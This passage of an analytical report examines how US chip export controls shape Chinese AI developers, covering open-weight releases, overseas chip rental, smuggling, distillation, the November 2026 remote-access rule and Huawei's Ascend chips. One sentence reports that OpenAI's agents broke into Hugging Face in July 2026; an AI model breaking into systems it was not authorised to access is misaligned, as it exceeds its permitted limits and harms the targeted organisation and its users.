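| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 (video) | Closed |
| Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 (video) | Closed |

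The companies with closed models all have large businesses besides AI, and apps or cloud services where they can sell their AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu mainly make models, so they depend more on outsiders noticing those models.

### How a chip shortage could encourage openness

A developer that sells access to a model needs chips to run it for customers. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users while also training their next models. If a start-up publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips.

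The strength of this incentive depends on whether chips are expensive or unavailable. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to serve 100 customers, but 300 want its model. If it can't get more chips, publishing the weights loses it no sales as long as the first 100 customers stay, because it couldn't have served the other 200 anyway. If it can buy more chips and still make a profit, publishing the weights means giving up those 200 customers. Moonshot seems to have run out of chips in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3.

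Few users can run such a large model themselves, though. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Storing them would take 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 18 after compression. Moonshot recommended a system of at least 64 AI chips for K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

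In practice, most of the extra chips have to come from hosting companies, which run the model and sell access to it. Those outside China can use Nvidia's newest products. Moonshot has also kept a claim on this business. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting K3.1 Pro must sign an agreement with Moonshot.

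Outside developers can also improve an open model using their own chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard with versions that outsiders had adapted from them. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so it is least helpful at the frontier. It also arose partly because there were 1,792 adapted models and only 189 official ones, and the best of many attempts usually owes something to luck.

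Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Wide adoption can attract engineers and make a model the standard choice. These benefits would appeal to a developer with plenty of chips too, but they matter more to a laboratory that can't attract attention by training the largest model.

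Another argument for open weights is that nobody abroad can switch off a local copy. American companies do refuse Chinese customers. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic estimated it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese users. But nobody abroad can switch off a closed Chinese model running in a Chinese data centre either, so the argument better explains why Chinese companies want domestic models than why those models should be open.

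### What Jin and colleagues found

Jin and colleagues searched government documents, programmers' activity and research papers for a link between American policy and Chinese openness. In the Chinese documents, which go back to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, they found three recurring reasons for supporting openness: drawing more developers and companies into a shared ecosystem, setting common technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. They acknowledge that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls escalated.

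For programmers' activity, they used GitHub, a site where people share code. A user who wants to work on someone else's project can "fork" it, which means copying it into their own account. Jin and colleagues counted forks of projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking, in August 2022;
- the first chip controls in October 2022;
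- the stricter controls of October 2023;
- the memory and equipment controls of December 2024.

Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the series associated with the United States, compared with the week before each event. The Chinese increase is one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The difference between the two countries was largest around the events that directly restricted access to advanced compute. The researchers made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation.

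The split between Chinese and American forks is rough, because the researchers inferred location from the time of day. They assigned forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and on that clock the Chinese series would also include the European working day and the American morning. The Chinese series covers 18 of the 24 hours, so an increase spread evenly around the clock would add three times as many forks to it as to the American series. The reported increase was twelve times as large in the Chinese series as in the American one, so the uneven split of hours can't easily explain the whole gap, but some of the forks counted as Chinese must have come from elsewhere.

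Other news could have caused some of the increase. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, two weeks after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule. Comparing language-model projects with other software doesn't remove the effect of AI news that Chinese programmers found especially interesting. The events of 2022 also came before ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked on language models.

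Even if the controls did cause the increase in forks, it shows only that programmers were interested in open software, including American software, and not why a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot published its weights. Jin and colleagues also found that the number of Chinese open models rose rapidly after 2022, but ChatGPT's release could also explain that. They describe their results as associations, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

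The study's third part covers research papers posted online between 2022 and the end of 2025. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms describing ways to save compute, such as shrinking a model, adapting one by retraining only a few parameters, answering questions faster, or running on phones and other small devices. After the October 2022 controls, China's output of papers on these topics rose relative to America's.

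Their measure counts papers, once for each author, rather than shares of each country's output. Suppose China and America each start with 100 AI papers, 10 of them about saving compute. If China's total grew to 200 and America's to 120, and the share stayed at 10%, China would have 20 such papers and America 12. China would then lead by eight papers without any change in either country's priorities. Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese AI research grew sharply relative to American research, so overall growth may account for part of the shift.

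Most of the topics they name are about making models cheaper to adapt or run, so the shift is weak evidence of a greater effort to catch up at the frontier.

Jin and colleagues also traced who uses Chinese models. American and Chinese researchers mention the models in papers at broadly similar rates, but American patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal and political caution keeps companies from disclosing that they use the models.

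### Other reasons to publish weights

Chinese officials supported openness before the controls began. Webster notes that when Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, he was using a phrase from China's 2017 AI plan, where it referred to sharing software and technical advances in general. Publishing weights therefore fitted existing policy, but ChinaTalk says government money for open-source models has not materialised.

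Meta, which faced no chip shortage from export controls, published the weights of its Llama models. Commey describes its case for doing so as largely commercial. Businesses want to customise their models, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier, and Meta benefits if many of them build on Llama. Commey adds that releasing a model can make a competitor's product harder to sell at a high price. This suits a company whose own model isn't the best, since it has less revenue to lose.

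Late entrants also have to win customers' trust. A foreign company may not want to send confidential documents to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack. Commercial American services had refused to process the attack commands, and running GLM itself kept the evidence in-house.

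Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, describes a Chinese tech culture that "famously refuses to pay for software". A free model can still bring in money indirectly. Jordamøn cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who argued that developers who run Qwen on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for their finished products.

The developers' own explanations in these accounts are more about customers than chips. Alibaba said it was publishing models to lower costs and remove barriers for users, and Wu pointed to cloud sales. Webster, an outside analyst, makes the connection with scarce chips. A company might not want to tell customers that it can't serve them, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have been fairly open about their shortages elsewhere.

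### Why Alibaba's best model is closed

Expensive chips can also be a reason to keep a model closed. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers closed models in early 2026 because they needed revenue, as they had far less investment than their American rivals and still had to pay for chips. A company that releases the weights of its best model lets other companies host it and compete for customers.

Alibaba doesn't seem to have withheld Qwen4-Max's weights in order to charge more. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while Alibaba charged overseas users $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it had promised to publish. Because Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, customers have to buy access from Alibaba or a company it chooses.

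Security and Chinese policy may also have played a part. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's technical thresholds, including 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Selling access over a network would remain exempt. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, the day after the public consultation ended.

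K3.1 Pro is larger still, yet Moonshot published its weights during the consultation. Moonshot may have been less worried about the rules, or may have wanted to publish before they took effect. It removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba and Tencent also reduced their new models' ability to carry out attacks.

### Is openness escalation or retreat?

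Publishing a trained model's weights takes little effort, so openness alone is weak evidence of escalation. Training takes much more effort, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have continued to train large general-purpose models. A lab that had given up on the frontier could have adapted someone else's open model for much less money.

These laboratories have also kept selling their models. Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro, offers a faster version, and sold access for 12 days before publishing the weights. For a laboratory that still sells its models, publishing weights is mainly a cheaper way to compete for users and influence. It becomes a partial retreat from selling when the laboratory leaves paying customers to hosting companies because it lacks the chips to serve them.

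With more chips, Moonshot would therefore have more to lose by publishing its weights, and it might keep its best models closed, as Alibaba has. If it still published them, that would suggest the chip shortage had never been its main reason for doing so.

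## How far did overseas rental, smuggling and distillation offset the controls?

Until November 2026, rented and smuggled chips supplied roughly half of China's compute, and distillation helped Chinese developers make up for some of the compute they still lacked. Washington had not really cut these developers off, so their persistence is poor evidence of whether a real cutoff would discourage them.

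In the lottery contest model, if the laggard pays 60% more for compute, as the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates, its spending falls by only 5%, which is too little to detect in budgets that were growing severalfold. If closing the overseas routes raised the laggard's cost to four times the leader's, its spending would fall by a further third. Chinese behaviour before November 2026 is therefore mostly evidence of how a laggard responds to a mild handicap.

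The same routes also made one form of escalation less urgent, because a company that could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had less reason to rebuild its software for Huawei's. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Chinese firms had treated home-grown chips as a backup until the November rule made them a priority.

### Rented chips

US officials repeated in May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But a company from another country could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia or Indonesia, and rent out their computing power over a network.

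Tencent's demand for chips kept growing. In August 2025 it said it had enough to train its models for several years, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. That December, reports emerged that the Japanese cloud company Datasection would provide it with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. An Oracle lease that later fell through would have added 100,000 more. If these reports are right, rental let Tencent compete harder than it had planned to.

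Some developers depend on rental more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected China's overseas compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, The Straits Times reports. That increase equals about two fifths of IFP's October total for all Chinese compute. If this route closed, Chinese developers would therefore lose more future growth than compute they already use.

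### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimated range, smuggled chips were equivalent to 290,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 140 times the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, though they presumably belong to many owners. Wall Street Journal reporting in the Hindustan Times describes several large Chinese clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Industry insiders told the Journal that these clusters fall far short of the demand for training.

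The line between renting and smuggling is not always clear. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Megaspeed, a cloud company that built data centres in South-East Asia, had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to go to China. If this is true, an analyst who assumed the chips were still in South-East Asia would have counted them as overseas compute.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to the Hindustan Times. This should make future smuggling harder, but Chinese companies already have the chips counted in these estimates.

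### Distillation

Distillation doesn't supply any chips, but it saves a developer from producing all of its own training examples.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Lin reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse.

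Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. That statement came two months before Anthropic published its figure, and it does not rule out that Moonshot distilled American models. An unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot does distil them, and that it has begun using Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to distil.

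Developers who use distillation still need many chips for pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of text. If each of the 200 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about 165 times as many. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later refinement of a model, while limits on rented compute affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

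Distillation can improve a Chinese model even if the compute gap stays the same. It is an ambiguous sign of effort, because collecting another model's answers and training on them takes work but may also replace research the developer would otherwise have done itself.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. According to its press release (BIS, 2026), dated a day earlier, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

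Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is BIS's existing score for a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

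That is not much compute for training a large model. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 750 chips would take about five months to complete V3's main training run and more than 14 months to complete V4-Pro's. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale.

The limit applies to single sites and to "linked data centres", whose network lets them share work and copy data as if they were one facility. Without this provision, a cloud company could have split a large cluster into several small sites and stayed below the threshold at each. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) notes that the text doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to each customer's use or to all customers' combined use. If a centre rents 400 H100s to each of three Chinese companies, the relevant total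 could be 400 or 1,200.

Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. An operator that starts providing Chinese companies with compute above the threshold needs permission, even if it had no part in the original export.

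The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those behind online shops and social media feeds, but not systems that generate text, images or software. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption where it states that operators serving recommendation systems will need a licence after 90 days.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower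 export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule required. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that the company had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries altogether.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Lin reports that BIS, in guidance released on 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would consider requests case by case. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies to most direct sales to China, so the rule may not close the route completely.

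### The dispute over legal authority

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. Its authority covers exports of goods, software and technology, and it had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law.

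The new rule addresses this by treating a change in who uses the chips as a transfer of the chips. BIS also says some earlier rental deals already needed a licence, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

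The rule is also unclear about what happens to operators that miss the February deadline. They would "face future export restrictions", which could mean only that they lose access to new chips. AnJie Broad thinks they could also face fines or a place on the Entity List. An operator that doesn't need more Nvidia chips might risk missing the deadline if it expected no other penalty.

### The first responses

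The evidence on how Chinese developers responded ends in early December, more than two months before that deadline, and much of it comes from unnamed people. Tencent's executives spoke on the record, in an earnings call that The Straits Times covered in *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

| Developer | Reported response | Reported by | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Its next AI model will probably take longer to develop | The Straits Times, from an earnings call | Forced cut in compute |
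| Alibaba | It could lower its long-term data-centre target | The Straits Times, citing its chief executive | Mainly a forced cut, possibly some discouragement |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian centre that would serve it | The Straits Times | Forced cut |
| Moonshot | It scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia | The Business Times, citing The Information | Probably a forced cut |
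| Moonshot | It is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers | The Business Times, from an unnamed source | Escalation |
| Zhipu | Its GLM-5.5 model is behind schedule | The Business Times, from unnamed sources | Forced delay, with causes older than the rule |
| DeepSeek | It limited its chatbot to free compute for training | Hindustan Times, from unnamed sources | Forced by a shortage, but the priority on training suggests escalation |
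| DeepSeek | It is training its V5 model on Huawei chips | Hindustan Times, from unnamed sources | Escalation that began before the rule |

Tencent expects to train its next model more slowly because it will have fewer advanced chips, but it has not said it will reduce its efforts. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that the company plans to keep investing in compute until 2028. Its president, Martin Lau, expects Chinese suppliers to catch up. Tencent doesn't expect to lose much cloud revenue, because its cloud business mostly runs models that are already trained, which it can do on Chinese chips.

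In ByteDance's case, the bankers made the decision, so the company might not get the compute even if it wanted it as much as ever. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that bankers are at risk if an overseas data centre can't get a licence, because the centre may lose the customer whose payments were supposed to repay the loan, and the chips that secure the loan may lose value.

Alibaba is the hardest case to classify. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years, so it still wants chips. But if it builds fewer data centres because expensive chips make them a poor investment, that is discouragement in the contest-theory sense. Wu said Alibaba was already training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Moving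 money from data centres to those chips would suggest escalation, while moving it into e-commerce would suggest retreat.

The new rule can't explain most of Zhipu's delay so far. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was already late a week after the rule took effect. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could now push the release into 2027. Zhipu has at least not scaled back its plans to suit its chips. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November.

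DeepSeek had also begun training V5 before the rule, so its use of Huawei chips must be a response to earlier shortages or to pressure from Beijing. That use is a sign of escalation even if the chips prove inadequate.

Moonshot could lose the most. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if the company lost all of its overseas access, Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, and compute available in China could not make up for the lost chips. This is one person's estimate, and Moonshot had not lost all of its overseas access by early December.

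Smaller developers may be forced to give up. According to the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and need to keep releasing models to raise money. A shortage of chips delays their models, which may put off investors and leave less money for chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told The Straits Times that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent compute from their larger rivals.

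Discouragement could also appear among staff before it affects budgets. A Shanghai investor warned that top engineers without access to chips might change jobs or leave China. However, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist who wrote a widely shared post about Chinese AI's "darkest hour", told AFP that developers were worried but "not yet depressed", and that the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips.

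## How far has Huawei got in replacing Nvidia's chips?

Chinese developers who lose their rented Nvidia chips will have to rely mainly on Huawei, which can't yet make enough chips to replace them. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that together they will provide less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships that year. Of China's responses to the controls, Huawei's expansion best fits escalation, but it has done little to narrow the compute gap.

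### From the blacklist to the 910C

Huawei's AI chip project began before the first US chip controls in 2022. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 the department also barred foreign foundries from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, which ended the company's legal access to TSMC. By then Huawei already had a line of AI chips called Ascend, and had released software for it in 2018.

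*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei had lost access to TSMC, so it had a reason to build factories even without the 2022 rules, and some of the equipment will make phone chips. Still, a discouraged company would not spend this much.

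Huawei's main products in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the two-die 910C. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They think output would have been far lower without the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. The 910C's memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Output in those years is therefore better evidence of Huawei's skill at obtaining foreign parts than of China's ability to manufacture the chips itself.

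### Smaller dies and slower memory

The next generation, the Ascend 950, has to depend much more on SMIC, so Huawei gave it smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C's are about 665. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is e^(−D × A), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per square millimetre.

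Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a defect rate, D, of about 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that rate, 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller 950 dies also fit on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a foundry cuts them. Huawei would therefore get 3.3 times as many 950s as 910Cs from each wafer. A 950 has only about 64% of a 910C's arithmetic speed, but the total computing power from each wafer would still roughly double. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, and the gain would be smaller if that rate were lower than the one assumed here.

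In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire treats the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume. He may well be right, but a weaker chip would also make sense if Huawei wanted the most computing power from a limited number of good wafers.

Huawei also compromised on memory. The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR, which went into production in early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Epoch AI infers, partly from an apparent photograph of the chip, that this memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops, than to true HBM. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design.

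The 950PR suits prefill, the first of the two stages of running a model, in which the chip processes the user's whole prompt. It can apply each parameter it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens at once, so slow memory does little harm. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each step. Reading all 128 gigabytes of its memory takes the 950PR 80 milliseconds, which limits it to about 12 steps a second if the model fills that memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of faster memory and could read all of it in 36 milliseconds. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it sells for decode and training.

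### The roadmap to 2029

Huawei updated its chip plans at its annual conference in September 2026. The table lists specifications from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, with arithmetic speed converted into H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Planned release | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
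|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | early 2025 | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 1.0 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 3.6 (preliminary) | 384 | 38.4 (preliminary) |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will match the H100's arithmetic speed in 2027, five years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. Huawei originally planned the 960DT for late 2027 but moved it three quarters earlier.

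The new date changes the widely used comparison in which Nvidia's best chip is about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected that gap, which comes from comparing Nvidia's Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with the 950, at 2,000 trillion. The brokerage Bernstein's estimate that a 950 offers 6% of Rubin's performance, quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reflects the same ratio. The 960DT should manage 4,000 trillion, which would cut the gap to about nine times, still wider than the sevenfold gap between the 950 and Nvidia's B300.

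An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei any more memory, though. The 960DT has twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed and twice its memory, so a fixed supply of HBM would support the same total arithmetic speed with either chip.

### What supernodes add, and what they cost

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them into a supernode, a system whose network is fast enough for the chips to work as one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips, which equal about 300 H100s by the table's measure. Nvidia's competing system has 72 chips and equals about 180 H100s, by Nvidia's specifications.

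The larger number of chips makes the system expensive to run. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the CloudMatrix's power draw at nearly four times that of the Nvidia system, so the CloudMatrix does less than half as much computation per unit of electricity. China's plentiful power makes this easier to accept than it would be elsewhere.

Prices are less certain because neither company publishes a simple list. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the same memory speed per dollar. A buyer who chooses Huawei's chip therefore gives up much less if they mainly want to run finished models than if they want to train them. At $20,000 each, the 8,192 chips in Huawei's largest 950-based system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, would cost about $164 million,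 excluding networking equipment.

The other drawback is congestion, which grows with the number of chips. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others at once. The CloudMatrix also guarantees its chips full speed, at 0.4 terabytes a second. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips. It puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have a short, direct connection, but data for a distant chip has to cross links that many others are using. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second in each direction for every chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Huawei hasn't published how much data can travel from one half of the machine to the other, which outsiders would need to know to judge how well it handles a large training run.

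Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement fairly well. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs only a few, and the messages between chips are small. But software has to keep most of the traffic local, and the many optical links add parts that can fail.

It is unclear whether anyone is using a full-sized SuperPoD. The system Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 AI chips, and Tom's Hardware found no 8,192-chip version on the company's website. Huawei says its 950 supernodes are in large-scale commercial use but doesn't give their size. Its claims for the older system are easier to believe. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes based on the 910C. At 384 chips each, those would need about 384,000 910Cs, well below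 the number Huawei shipped in 2025 alone.

### CANN and DeepSeek's training runs

AI developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly and instead rely on software that divides the work among the chip's arithmetic units and manages its memory. Nvidia's software is called CUDA, and almost everyone in the field has learned to use it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind.

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

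Huawei has since changed the hardware to make programming easier. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time. The 950 can also run many separate threads side by side, as Nvidia's chips do, which makes it easier to adapt code written for CUDA. This feature takes up some of the 950's reduced die area. In September 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei released Ascend programming tools based on TileLang, a language that also works with Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that they developed the tools on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950s.

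It is unclear how many people use Huawei's AI chip software, CANN. Tom's Hardware reports more than four million developers, but Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said its AI chip ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The larger number may include everyone who ever registered. If the smaller one is closer to regular use, few programmers are finding and fixing problems.

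A shortage of Nvidia chips could speed up Huawei's progress. When DeepSeek has to use Huawei's Ascend chips, its engineers run into faults that Huawei can correct, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia improved its CUDA software in much the same way, through years of work with leading AI companies. Huawei's progress has been slow so far because Chinese developers have still chosen Nvidia when they could.

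Huawei has made some progress since R2. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is a much easier test than training such a model from scratch. It accounted for only about 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3.

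DeepSeek's V5 will be the real test of Huawei's chips, and reports differ on how far DeepSeek has got. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes only a plan, citing a Chinese newspaper. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the 950 as the core hardware and suggests that full training may come in 2027. Unnamed sources told the Hindustan Times in November that training had already begun, but they may have meant trial runs.

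The number of chips need not be an obstacle to training another model like V4-Pro. At a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 950DTs could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's main training run in about eight weeks. It would be harder to keep that many chips working together for that long, with software that failed on R2. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, but to run its models rather than train them. An order that large shows considerable confidence in Huawei's chips for serving users, even if V5 fails.

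### What SMIC can make

Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise density by only 20%, and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until at least 2030. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

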